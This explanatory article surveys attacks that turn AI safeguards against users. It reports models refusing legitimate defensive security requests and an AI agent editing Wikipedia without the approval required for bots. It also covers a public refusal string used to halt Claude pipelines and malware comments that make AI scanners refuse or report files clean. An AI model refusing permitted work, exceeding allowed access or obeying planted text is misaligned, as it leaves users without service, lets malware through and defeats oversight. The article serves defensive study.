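# When AI safety mechanisms themselves become attack surfaces

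## What does it mean to attack with a safety mechanism?

A safeguard is any mechanism meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, such as a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, a filter that blocks messages, a program that suspends accounts, or a switch that halts a machine. Most attackers try to get past safeguards, but some try to trigger them because the safeguard's action itself does the damage.

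*GuardBreaker*, by the security company ESET, describes a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The group had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment, which is text that a computer skips when it runs the program. The comment was meant for AI scanners, which read the whole file. A language model (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, which reads and writes text) normally declines such a request, so a scanner built on one might stop at the comment, before it reached the malicious code. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes a similar file and points out that its makers only needed the model to stop reading, not to label the file safe.

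In a jailbreak, the best-known attack on AI safeguards, the attacker words a harmful request so that the safeguard doesn't trigger. The malware comment instead succeeds when the safeguard does trigger, arguably just as its designers intended, on text that someone planted for that purpose.

### The safeguards and what they read

How far an outsider can misuse a safeguard depends on what the safeguard reads, who can influence that material, and what the safeguard can do.

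A trained refusal is a model's habit of declining requests it classifies as harmful. Developers instil it by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The habit applies to everything the model reads, so a web page or a file can trigger it as well as the user's own question. If a company has built the model into a larger process, a refusal stops that process too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes refusals of harmless requests to the harmless wording that harmful training examples also contain, which training ties to refusal along with the rest. In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it declined were closer to such wording than the harmless requests it answered.

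A guardrail is a separate filter or model that inspects inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can block them. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs. Rule-based guardrails check for keywords, tool names or permissions; they are fast and predictable but ignore context. Classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, score the material against a fixed list of harms and block whatever scores above a threshold. Reasoning guardrails are language models that write out an analysis before giving a verdict. Developers favour this last design for agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code or clicking through websites, because whether an action is safe often depends on what came before it. The guardrail therefore reads the agent's proposed action along with the whole record of the task, including every page, file and message the agent has fetched.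 According to the paper, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two commercial coding agents, use guardrails of this kind to approve actions automatically.

A user can hardly tell a guardrail's block from a model's trained refusal. But a guardrail that blocks a request sends back a fixed message, and the model never receives the request. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to count the two separately. In one comparison, two guarded systems refused 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests, but the guardrail produced 99 of the first system's refusals and none of the second's. An operator facing a sudden wave of refusals needs the same separate counts, because repairing the guardrail will not help if the model is refusing.

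A monitor checks a system's behaviour as it runs, or reads its logs afterwards, and flags anything suspicious. Some monitors can also pause a task. A monitor's input includes whatever the system has read or written, so an outsider who can get text into the logs can influence the monitor. In many cases the alarms go to people, who have limited time to review them.

A watermark detector checks a text or an image for a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that some developers put into their models' output. The detector only reports whether the signal is present, but a platform may remove a picture because of that report, or a school may accuse a student. Anyone who can create or edit the text or image can try to influence the result.

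Automatic enforcement is software that suspends accounts, deletes content or files reports when the evidence against a user passes some threshold. That evidence consists largely of other safeguards' verdicts and other users' complaints, so a stranger may be able to supply it. A shutdown switch halts a model, an agent or a whole data centre. It takes few inputs, perhaps a command with valid credentials or an alarm from a monitor, so few people can influence it without stealing the credentials or learning to trigger the alarm.

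### Errors in both directions

A safeguard produces a false positive when it flags something harmless and a false negative when it misses something harmful. It may also give no verdict because it crashes, times out or declines to answer, an outcome that tables of these errors usually leave out.

| | Safeguard fires | Safeguard stays silent | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful material | Correct block | False negative: the harm gets through | The harm gets through if the system fails open |
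| Harmless material | False positive: a legitimate user loses the service | Correct pass | The user loses the service if the system fails closed |

When a safeguard gives no verdict, a system that fails open lets the action or content through, and one that fails closed blocks it. Every deployed system does one or the other, even if nobody chose which. Failing open helps an attacker who wants to get something past the safeguard, while failing closed helps one who wants to block legitimate use.

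An AI grader can withhold verdicts mostly where there is harm to report, which is the behaviour the makers of the malware comment were hoping for. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a test of several defences against jailbreaks, in which an AI grader judged whether each attack had drawn out something harmful. The grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. Of these refusals, 197 came under a single type of attack, and the attack had worked in 152 of them. Counting a refusal as "no breach" would have understated the attackers' success by 7 to 9 percentage points per defence.

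The malware case also shows that an alarm in one component can make the whole system miss a threat. The weapons text triggers the model's safety mechanism, which leaves the malware scan unfinished. If the operator treats an unfinished scan as a clean one, the result is a false negative.

False positives are common even when nobody is trying to cause them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often language models refused legitimate requests from people defending computer networks. The models refused 43.8% of requests to help harden a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" at 2.72 times the rate of neutrally worded ones, and they refused more often when defenders explained that they had authorisation. The paper calls the result "safety-induced denial-of-service". Denial of service normally means an attack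 that makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users. No attacker took part in this study, but its findings are useful to attackers because they show which kinds of wording already make models refuse legitimate requests.

An ordinary false-positive rate is a poor guide to the danger because it is averaged over normal traffic, which an attacker does not send. A guardrail that wrongly blocks one normal document in a thousand may block a harmless document every time if an attacker designed it to trigger the guardrail. The relevant figure is the adversarial false-positive rate, which measures how often a safeguard fires on harmless material when an attacker is trying to make it fire.

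Few researchers have measured attacks that turn a safeguard against its users. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) observed that jailbreaks got most of the attention while earlier studies overlooked denial of service through false positives. Surveys of the field support this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found that the literature concentrated on jailbreaks and prompt injection. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorted 284 attacks on agents into eight classes by mechanism, none of which is defined by turning a safeguard against its users. Its selection criteria may partly explain this, because they excluded general losses of performance and required an effect beyond an undesirable text response, so a plain refusal might not have qualified.

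The emphasis on jailbreaks is understandable because people build safeguards to stop harmful output. A jailbreak proves that a safeguard has failed, whereas a wrongly refused request looks like an annoyance. Benchmarks reflect this view. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests guardrails for AI systems that act in a physical or simulated space, measures "defense effectiveness" under attack. It treats the false-positive rate as a matter of "usability" and measures it on safe instructions. A guardrail could score well on both and still be easy to trigger on purpose.

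### Routes for planted text

Many of these attacks use prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material a model reads and the model treats that text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. The applicant doesn't need access to the system, because the recruiter gives it the CV.

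Refusal-triggering text is text planted so that a model or guardrail will decline to process the material around it. It can be an instruction, and ESET classifies the weapons comment as a very simple prompt injection. But a passage on a forbidden subject may be enough without any instruction, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would find none in it.

The same text can reach a model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and has a model answer from them. Companies use RAG to let a model answer from their own files or the web. If an outsider can add a document to the collection, they can use it to make the system refuse harmless questions, which is called a blocking attack. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) presents a version in which the document contains no instructions and only makes the topic of the question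 seem dangerous. Models from different developers share many criteria for refusal, so an attacker can prepare the document on one model and use it against another.

### Four kinds of attack

The most direct attack is to make the safeguard fire. Zhang, Xiong and Mao put the aim into symbols. Let *f* be the safeguard and *m* a harmless request, where *f(m)* = 0 means that the request passes and *f(m)* = 1 that the safeguard blocks it. The attacker looks for an alteration *g* such that

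*f(m)* = 0 but *f(g(m))* = 1,

ideally for every harmless *m*. In their scenarios the attacker makes the alteration in the prompt template, the fixed text that a user's software wraps around each request, for instance by breaking into the software or by offering a doctored template for download. The attacker may know the safeguard's internal parameters or may only be able to send it queries and watch the answers. Alternatively, the attacker leaves the request alone and corrupts *f*, by slipping poisoned examples into the data on which a developer trains the model. With a backdoor, a variant of that method, the model behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears.

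Some attackers need far less access to their victims. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails that inspect images. The attacker alters harmless pictures too slightly for a person to notice, posts them online and waits for other people to use them. The attacker needs a copy of the guardrail to work on, but anyone can download one if the model is openly published. The immediate victims are the users whose requests fail. The company that loses their business is also a victim, and a competitor might attack for that reason. The attacker may also gain if frustrated users switch the guardrail off. In the malware case, the victim is the owner of the infected computer, and the attacker gains concealment.

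An attacker can also exhaust the safeguard. Zhou and colleagues planted text that resembles a reasoning guardrail's own checklist, which kept the guardrail analysing long after it should have reached a verdict. The agent cannot act until the verdict arrives. The attacker only needs to place the text where the agent will read it, on a web page or in a shared file, and the harm can spread to every agent that relies on the same guardrail. ESET warns of a similar attack on human review, in which attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that require human approval and profit from the delay. These attacks stop a system that fails closed, but if the system fails open, the next action goes through unchecked.

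Attackers can exploit safeguards that look for a mark by forging it. This is called spoofing, and it means making content carry a watermark or provenance mark (a label recording where it came from) that it should not have. The attacker must learn enough about the mark to imitate it, or find a way to move a genuine one onto other material. The victim might be a photographer whose real picture now passes for AI output, or a developer whose model appears to have written something vile. In both cases, a trusted detector supports a false claim about where the content came from.

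In the remaining kind of attack, the attacker turns the safeguard's power to punish or shut down against a victim. Planting forbidden-looking material in someone else's account or filing false complaints may be enough, but misusing a shutdown switch requires stolen credentials, an insider's help or control over whatever condition triggers it. The victim loses an account, a reputation or a running system, and the attacker silences a critic, removes a rival or gains a means of extortion. This kind of attack can overlap with the others. An image guardrail typically reports which rule the user appears to have broken, and the attacker whom Shi and colleagues describe can choose that rule. They note that a service may escalate its enforcement after such a flag, which would turn a nuisance into an accusation against the user.

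### The common cause

All four require a safeguard that must read material an attacker can write and that has power over someone else.

Security engineers call a program that is tricked into misusing its permissions a "confused deputy". Norman Hardy published the standard example in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a protected directory on a shared computer because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills. AI safeguards can be misused in the same way. An attacker has no permission to block another person's request or halt another company's agent, but can write part of the input to a safeguard that does.

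Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by checking whose permission applies, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. Consistent with this, 52 of the 57 attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues class as prompt injection in the *Agents of Chaos* catalogue take effect when the system processes content that the attacker controls. A guardrail for agents is more exposed than most components because it reads such content before every action.

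A firm boundary would stop planted instructions, but much of the problem would remain because some safety mechanisms can be triggered without them. A filter that searches documents for weapons content can fire on a document that contains some, even if the document includes no instructions, and a watermark detector doesn't follow instructions. Designers also cannot simply cut off a mechanism's input or remove its power to act. A guardrail that ignored web pages would miss the commands hidden in them, and a detector would not protect anyone if its reports were ignored.

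## What happens when a fixed string can stop a model?

Anthropic published, in its documentation, a line of text that made its Claude models stop. An attacker who wanted to trigger this safeguard could look up the text instead of having to guess what would work, as attackers usually do.

To help developers test how their software handles refusals, Anthropic gave them a long, random-looking string that made Claude refuse when sent as a prompt. Many developers who build on Claude stream its answers, showing the text piece by piece as the model produces it. From the Claude 4 models onwards, classifiers watch the stream and can cut it off partway. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the developer's software then receives the text so far, a field that gives the stop reason as "refusal", and no message to show the user. Software that expects a complete answer may handle this badly, and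 the string let developers check for that without writing a request that really broke the rules.

The same page told developers to remove or change the refused turn before continuing the conversation. If they didn't, the refusals would go on.

### How one line becomes a lasting outage

A language model doesn't remember a conversation from one request to the next. The software around it usually stores the conversation and sends it all again with every new message. Suppose that a company uses Claude to sort support tickets in one long-running session:

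1. Someone pastes the string into a ticket. They need no access to the company's systems beyond the right to complain.
2. The software adds the ticket to the model's context, the text that the model reads for a given request, alongside the company's own instructions.
3. The response ends with the stop reason "refusal".
4. The software keeps the ticket in the stored conversation.
5. The next ticket arrives, the software sends the history again with the string still in it, and that response ends too. Every later one fails until somebody cleans the history.

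Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, calls such an injection "sticky". Without the stored history, it would block only one answer at a time. Frichette also lists other places where a model could read the string, including the document collections behind RAG systems, error logs that a tool passes to the model, and group chats where one person can write to a shared history.

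The outage is also hard to detect. The current version of Anthropic's guide *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so an operator who watches only error rates will miss it. Refused requests in a batch are also marked as succeeded.

An attacker can also use such a string to hide something. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* considers an automated audit in which a model reads a document and decides which checks to run on it. A string in the footer ends the run before any check starts, and the record can look like a normal completion. Olejnik recommends that the operator treat the document as "assessment incomplete" and send it through another route. Frichette describes a customer of a shared service who plants the string in their own sessions so that an automated compliance check can't examine them. Both attacks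 depend on a system that fails open, meaning that it lets things through when a check doesn't finish, whereas the support desk is disrupted because it can't continue once the model stops.

### From the manual to a Wikipedia talk page

Public posts about the string spread in January 2026. Frichette credits the original post to Austin Parker. Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, reported that just giving Claude a link to the documentation page and asking what it was seemed to stop the model. She expected people to put the string in malicious programs to prevent analysis, or to use it against scrapers, programs that collect text from websites.

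Website owners adopted the string. Aphyr, a blogger tired of machine-written spam, added it to every page of his site to keep Claude away. In his tests, the string did not always work. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the live one, and it ignored the string in ordinary paragraphs, reacting only when the page marked the string up as computer code. One reader objected that publicity would lead somebody to write a filter for the string. Aphyr suggested asking Anthropic to remove it from the documentation. On 13 February, cerement (2026) posted the string on another personal site, in *of agents and refusals*, and remarked that it had circulated a couple of days earlier.

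In March, the string halted TomWikiAssist, an AI agent built on Claude that had been writing and editing Wikipedia articles without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that one editor used the string as a "kill switch" and another formally blocked the account after the bot stopped responding.

The operator's account comes from *The Refusal String Attack*, on the blog of the agent, TomWikiAssist. The blog is not an independent source, but its technical account fits the sequence above. Each time a scheduled program fetched the agent's talk page, the session ended. The logs contained usage-policy violations and no errors, which suggested that the cause was the agent's own behaviour rather than a line on a web page. Dropping Wikipedia from the agent's tasks didn't help, presumably because the stored context still contained the string. Finding the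 cause took twelve hours of debugging. The operator then added code to replace the string before the model could read it, and cleared the contaminated context from earlier runs.

Several days later an editor tried the string again and nothing happened. The Wikipedian reports that the editor searched the operator's public code and found changes made between the two attempts. This probably explains why the coverage conflicts. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) states that the kill switch didn't work, which is true only of the later attempt. Gizmodo drew on TomWikiAssist's blog post of 12 March, *The Interrogation* (2026), which mentions the string only to dismiss it as ineffective.

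Wikipedia's editors had a fair reason to want the agent stopped, and the string worked sooner than the formal block. But the string was indiscriminate and could also have stopped a reader's assistant that had only opened the talk page to summarise it. It offered little lasting protection against unwanted agents, since an operator who knew about it could filter it out with a simple text replacement.

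Frichette also lists malware as a place where the technique has appeared, but he gives only a reference and doesn't describe the sample. Schneier (2026) reports in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that other malware carries ordinary forbidden text for the same purpose. Frichette adds that as of May 2026 Anthropic had patched the behaviour and the string no longer triggered a refusal. Anthropic's guide no longer offers a test string.

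### The antivirus precedent

Antivirus companies faced much the same problem more than twenty years earlier. The EICAR test file, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, is a harmless 68-character program that antivirus companies have agreed their scanners will treat as a virus, so that customers can check whether their scanner works. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector is on.

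The original definition of the EICAR test file required the file to start with the 68 characters but set no limit on what came after them. Most scanners ignored the string if anything preceded it. *Giving the EICAR Test File Some Teeth* (Abrams, 1999) mentions one that could find it after other material, and experts disagreed over whether that counted as a false positive.

*The Winds of Change* (Willems, 2003) describes a worm that appeared in May 2002 and began with the EICAR test string, followed by its own malicious commands. Many antivirus products identified it as the test file, so a user would have seen a real worm reported as a harmless test. EICAR first proposed requiring the file to be exactly 68 bytes long, but antivirus experts objected that the wording was still not exact enough. After hearing from more than 40 people in the industry, Willems published a new definition on 1 May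 2003. The string must come first, only blank characters such as spaces and tabs may follow it, and the whole file may not exceed 128 characters. He wrote that the change was meant to make malicious use impossible.

*Throwback Thursday* (Grooten, 2018) mentions proof-of-concept denial-of-service attacks that add the string to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers each keep a copy of. A scanner that detects the string in one of these copies may lock the computer's owner out of that copy. The attack presumably works only against scanners that look for the string in places where its definition says it should not count.

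Still, under the 2003 definition, an article that quotes the EICAR string is not a test file. Anthropic's string had no equivalent restriction. The documentation suggested sending it as the prompt, but according to Frichette it worked anywhere in the context. If it had worked only as the entire prompt, the Wikipedia talk page would have been harmless.

The agent's blog instead contrasts people running the EICAR test on their own scanners with a stranger planting the refusal string. The makers of the EICAR file intended it to be used that way, but the 2002 worm shows that strangers planted it too. A more important difference is what happens after detection. An antivirus scanner typically quarantines the file and moves on to the next one, whereas Claude's interface left the text in place and relied on the developer to remove it.

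### The names that stopped ChatGPT

ChatGPT had already shown a similar weakness in late 2024, when users discovered that it stopped with an error if a conversation included the name David Mayer. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found in tests that the names of two American law professors had the same effect wherever they appeared in the prompt. Asking for the name backwards didn't avoid the error.

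The block was in the ChatGPT apps, not the underlying model. Willison noted in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for other software, saw no such errors. He also noted that many people on the list had complained about false statements ChatGPT made about them. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had falsely said was imprisoned for bribery. According to TechSpot, OpenAI added a fixed filter on his name after he threatened to sue.

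The reasons for some other entries remained disputed. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* described the filter as a cheap way to avoid legal threats and said that probably nobody outside OpenAI knew the full explanation. Benj Edwards, who had covered the story for Ars Technica, replied on Techdirt that the filter dated from April 2023 and the settlement with Hood. ZME Science reported that OpenAI blamed a tool for flagging David Mayer's name by mistake. The company removed that block, but several others stayed in place, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

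Ars Technica reported at the time how outsiders could use the filter. TechSpot's summary of that report describes an attack that interrupts a session with an image containing one of the names in barely legible type. The summary also says that putting a name on a web page could prevent ChatGPT from processing it, which some people might want. A little over a year later, Aphyr was deliberately using the same tactic against Claude.

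A name is more likely than a random string to trigger a stop by accident, because names appear in innocent documents. Anthropic's string is too long to occur by chance, but it is as easy to copy and paste as a name, so its length protected Claude's users only from accidental stops.

### Why a fixed trigger is different

Both triggers were public and deterministic, so an attacker could test one once on their own account and expect it to work on somebody else's system, without probing the target or knowing how the safeguard judged content.

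Ordinary forbidden text is a less reliable way to stop a model than a fixed string. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that such text, left inert in program code, had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in any of seven tests. Classifiers can also fire on material that nobody would think to plant. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit that sent harmless lists of digits to Claude Fable 5.1, found that the same forty digits were refused 44% of the time when written with spaces and never when written without them. A re-check in November found no refusals.

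A third property made the triggers dangerous to other people: the systems accepted them from any source. A public, perfectly reliable stop command does little harm if only the developer can send it. Both systems responded the same way whether the trigger came from a developer running a test, a user typing a name, or a stranger's web page that the model read.

### Whose fault was it?

Frichette argues that the string was "not a vulnerability in Claude itself" but a risk that arises when developers put untrusted text into a prompt without safeguards. This argument has considerable merit, since the model leaked nothing and took no harmful action. Anthropic had documented the refusal, the missing message and the need to reset the conversation, and a developer who followed those instructions would have lost one response instead of a whole service. Filtering out a known string is also far easier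 than filtering out prompt injections in general, which attackers can reword without limit.

The argument explains why the problem persisted better than it explains the trigger. Anthropic decided that a test command should work in live systems and from anywhere in the context. Its customers could only work around that decision, each on their own and only after hearing about the problem. TomWikiAssist's operator worked around it after a twelve-hour search. Clawdbot, a framework for personal AI assistants, had its own code for removing the string, according to a coding-session log on Traces.

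Anthropic was also an integrator, because it built some of the affected products itself. Frichette notes that the string affected Claude Code, and Aphyr's demonstration shows a web page causing Claude's chat service to pause a conversation. The patch in May resolved the practical problem by disabling the trigger at its source, much as EICAR had dealt with its own test file by narrowing the definition. An application that kept replaying a poisoned history can fairly be said to have an "integration fault", but the trigger itself was a design fault in Anthropic's interface.

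The patch did not remove the conditions for a lasting outage. Anthropic still tells developers in its guide that refusals will continue until they reset the context, and now also recommends retrying a refused request on a different Claude model. Ordinary refusals can still end an agent's work. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find software vulnerabilities, Claude Code running Opus 5 was blocked by such refusals in 42 runs, and 31 of those runs ended at the block. When a block interrupted the agent while it was building an exploit, the benchmark scored the run as a failure to trigger the vulnerability, so its results reflect both the agent's ability and the provider's blocking.

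## Why does malware now contain text that AI models refuse to read?

Anthropic could disable its test string because it was one known line of text. Malware authors have since added ordinary forbidden material to their files, such as requests for help with weapons, and no company can withdraw that. They do this because many defenders now ask a language model whether a file is dangerous, and a model that refuses to read the file can't report what it does.

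### How an AI scanner reads a file

Conventional scanners search files for known patterns. Malware authors try to defeat them with obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to read. JFrog explains that language models can often interpret obfuscated code and describe in plain English what a file is trying to do. They may also flag a large block of scrambled code as suspicious even if they can't decode it. Many development teams therefore have a model check a software package before they trust it. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study from the networking company Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reports that both commercial and open-source security tools increasingly include this step.

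A simple scanner works in four steps:

1. Software extracts the text of the file. For a script this is the whole file, and for a compiled program it is the readable text inside it.
2. The software writes a prompt telling the model that it is a malware analyst and asking whether the file is dangerous. It pastes the extracted text underneath.
3. The model reads the prompt and the file as one run of text and writes an analysis.
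4. The software turns the analysis into a verdict, and a person or another program acts on it, for example by allowing the package or quarantining it.

A refusal can come from the model at step 3, or from a guardrail that blocks the prompt before it reaches the model or cuts off the answer partway through. In each case, the software at step 4 receives a reply without a verdict.

The effect of a refusal depends on the code that handles the model's reply, which may be only a few lines long. Suppose the software raises an alarm only when the reply contains the word "malicious". A refusal probably doesn't contain it, so the scanner fails open and lets the file through without an alarm. JFrog attributes the harm to a scanner that treats "no answer" as "nothing found".

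### A false clean verdict and no verdict

Before attackers thought of making AI scanners refuse to read a file, they were already writing messages to persuade the scanners that it was harmless, for instance by describing it as a known test file and asking for a report of no issues. If this works, the model wrongly reports the file as clean. With refusal-triggering text, the attacker only needs to keep the model from giving a verdict and doesn't have to argue that the file is safe.

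Persuasion works only if the model gives more weight to a stranger's claim than to the code itself, and the claim can arouse suspicion. *Adversarial deception*, from the internet company Cloudflare, describes early tests that added notices falsely telling AI models the code was safe to snippets of roughly 1,500 words. Heavy assurances of safety made most non-frontier models more likely to detect the malicious code. Cloudflare cautions that these tests did not show what happens when an attacker scatters many such notices through a file or surrounds them with much more code.

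Forbidden text can work without deceiving the model. The model may interpret the file correctly and still not deliver its analysis, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. JFrog points out that making a model more cautious may even make the attack more reliable.

On the other hand, a missing verdict is much easier to notice. A false clean verdict looks the same in the records as a correct one, so the operator has no particular reason to check it. An operator who looks for refusals can find them, and whether a refusal does any harm depends on how the operator's own software handles an unfinished scan. Defenders can control that handling even if they can't stop the model from being deceived.

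Some attackers instead pad their files with large amounts of text. ESET mentions a package whose main file repeated a stock phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times before the malicious script began. The padding was apparently meant to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. A scanner that cuts long files short might read only the padding and call the file clean.

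### FRUITSHELL and its imitators

Fetterman traces the practice to January 2025 and a piece of malware called FRUITSHELL. The short script opens a reverse shell, a connection from the infected computer to the attacker, who can then send commands through it. Its author named the variables after fruit to make the code harder to follow, and added a two-line comment at the top to tell AI models that they needn't analyse the file and that it only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code for doing so.

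FRUITSHELL was a crude attempt at persuasion, but it was in real use. Google's Threat Intelligence Group lists it among the AI-related malware the group observed in 2025 and notes that the script is publicly available, according to Expert Insights' *New AI-Enabled Malware Adapts Its Behavior Mid-Attack*.

Other attackers copied the comment. Over the 15 months after somebody first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners, Talos found the same words in nine more scripts by at least four actors. None of these scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL. The borrowers ranged from people who wrote simple scripts to the makers of an advanced collection. The comment's spread is weak evidence that it worked, though. Pasting it takes almost no effort and doesn't affect how the program runs, so an attacker has little reason to test it first.

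### Hades

In June 2026, forbidden text appeared in the much larger Shai-Hulud campaign. Shai-Hulud is a worm, or self-spreading program, that travels through npm and PyPI, the public collections from which programmers install other people's JavaScript and Python code. It steals passwords and access keys from developers' computers. The attackers can use a stolen key to publish more infected packages under a trusted name.

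Security companies call one branch of the campaign Hades. SecurityWeek dates its second wave to 8 June. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports 23 newly identified malicious package versions on PyPI, beyond the 37 infected files Socket had reported a few days earlier. Some were versions of genuine research packages, including tools for describing patients' symptoms. Socket's count for the whole campaign had reached 471.

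The malicious JavaScript file in this wave begins with a long comment containing fake system instructions and forbidden content. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* describes the comment as an instruction to the model to help produce biological and nuclear weapons. Socket concludes that the attackers wrote the comment for scanners and analysts' assistants that pass the beginning of a file to a model without clearly marking that text as untrusted.

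Socket thinks the comment might make a model refuse, but it might also confuse the model about its task, fill its context with irrelevant material, or prompt it to classify the file before it reaches the malware. The attackers may not have had a single mechanism in mind. According to ESET, StepSecurity, another security company, found a prompt in the same broader campaign that told models to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

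The text seems to have been a late addition. Zscaler, a cloud security company, compares three waves of the campaign and lists evasion of AI scanners only for Hades on PyPI. However, JFrog found a similar opening in an npm package. The attackers also used other methods to avoid detection. In some packages, they hid the code that launched the malware in a compiled component, so that the Python source looked normal. One package held only a loader, which searched the computer for a malicious file that would have to arrive separately. These methods could defeat scanners that don't use AI.

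### GuardBreaker

ESET's account of GuardBreaker cites Socket's findings, so it came later. The script with the nuclear weapons request belonged to a group that ESET tracks as UAC-0099. It was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. The group had taken precautions against analysts before. In other recent attacks, its malware checked whether the computer was running IDA or Wireshark, which analysts use to take programs apart and inspect network traffic.

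ESET infers from the comment that the group thought the target's defences might include an AI system. This is reasonable, but the comment is evidence only of what the attackers expected, and the target may not have had one. ESET doesn't name any product that stopped at the comment or report that any scan failed because of it.

GuardBreaker still differs from Hades in how many scanners may check it. Any security company can examine an infected package on PyPI, because it is public. A script sent to one organisation may be checked only by that organisation's scanner, so one unfinished scan could let it through.

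### The fingerprinting script

A more elaborate example turned up by accident in October 2026. Browser fingerprinting identifies website visitors by small technical differences between their browsers, often found by having each browser draw a hidden picture and comparing the results. In *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, the pseudonymous reverse engineer veritas (2026) describes crawling 10,000 websites to collect these pictures, then looking up the script behind a favourite one.

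The script was obfuscated, as such scripts usually are, but some of its function names referred to poisons and lethal doses. It also contained a long string of invisible characters. veritas decoded the string and found a fake system prompt with requests for instructions on several forbidden subjects, including biological weapons, attacks on hospitals' computer systems, illegal drugs and tax evasion. It also contained references to the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which veritas believes were aimed at Chinese models.

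This design is harder to clean up than a comment, which a scanner can delete before the model reads the file. Function names are part of the working code, so a tool would have to replace them consistently throughout. The script also includes commands that would write forbidden text into files when it ran. An AI system that ran the script in an isolated test environment and then read the results could find the text there, even if somebody had removed it from the source.

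veritas asked Astra, an OpenAI model, to make the script readable, and explained that its names seemed to be there to prevent exactly this. Astra refused, citing safety risks around biological research. Switching on a setting called Daybreak Blue made no difference. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, did the work when given the same prompt, so the political references evidently did not stop it. This was an informal trial of one script, but it documents something that the Hades and GuardBreaker reports do not, namely an analyst losing a model's help in the middle of real work.

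It is less clear whether the script is malware. According to veritas, it seems to run malicious code, but only outside a browser and only on machines with a particular setting. Parts of that code look odd for a program meant to steal data. The lines that open files of passwords and keys discard what they read, and one command tries to download a program from an address reserved for private networks. The code could be bait meant to mislead scanners. Companies that sell protection against bots also have a commercial reason to keep outsiders from understanding their fingerprinting code.

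### One file, several models

JFrog ran the most direct test of whether such text works. The main file of an infected npm package from the Shai-Hulud campaign opened with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems. JFrog's researchers gave that file to several models in the ways people ordinarily use them: through chatbots, through the API, inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local computer.

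| Setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every setup tested | Blocked |
| Gemini, through the API | Blocked |
| Gemini, in its chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT | Read to the end; reported the planted prompt and the malware |
| DeepSeek | Read to the end; reported the planted prompt and the malware |
| Qwen, on a local computer | Read to the end; reported the planted prompt and the malware |

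JFrog attributes the split to whether a guardrail was applied before the analysis, not to the models' ability. The two Gemini results support this best, because the same file got through in the chatbot but was blocked in the API. A team that tried the file in the chatbot would have concluded that Gemini could handle it, and could then have built a scanner on the API.

The researchers could watch some of the blocked answers as they formed. The model was already correctly pointing out the suspicious code, the obfuscation and even the planted prompt. The guardrail then erased the unfinished analysis and showed the user a refusal, even though the prompt had not misled the model.

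JFrog says that a guardrail weighs the whole input, so the same text would cause a refusal even at the bottom of the file if a scanner submits the file in one piece. Putting the text at the top helps the attacker against an agent that reads a file in portions, because the agent may stop before it sees any code.

JFrog tested only one file, doesn't report how many times it repeated the test, and used general-purpose models instead of commercial malware scanners. It also warns that the results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. That may already have happened, since an OpenAI product read JFrog's file to the end in June and another OpenAI model refused veritas's script in October. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because the files were different and JFrog asked for an analysis while veritas asked for a readable version of the code. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*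 had found no effect when it left inert forbidden text in code for Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker who plants such text can't be sure how it will affect a particular scanner at a particular time.

### How often it works

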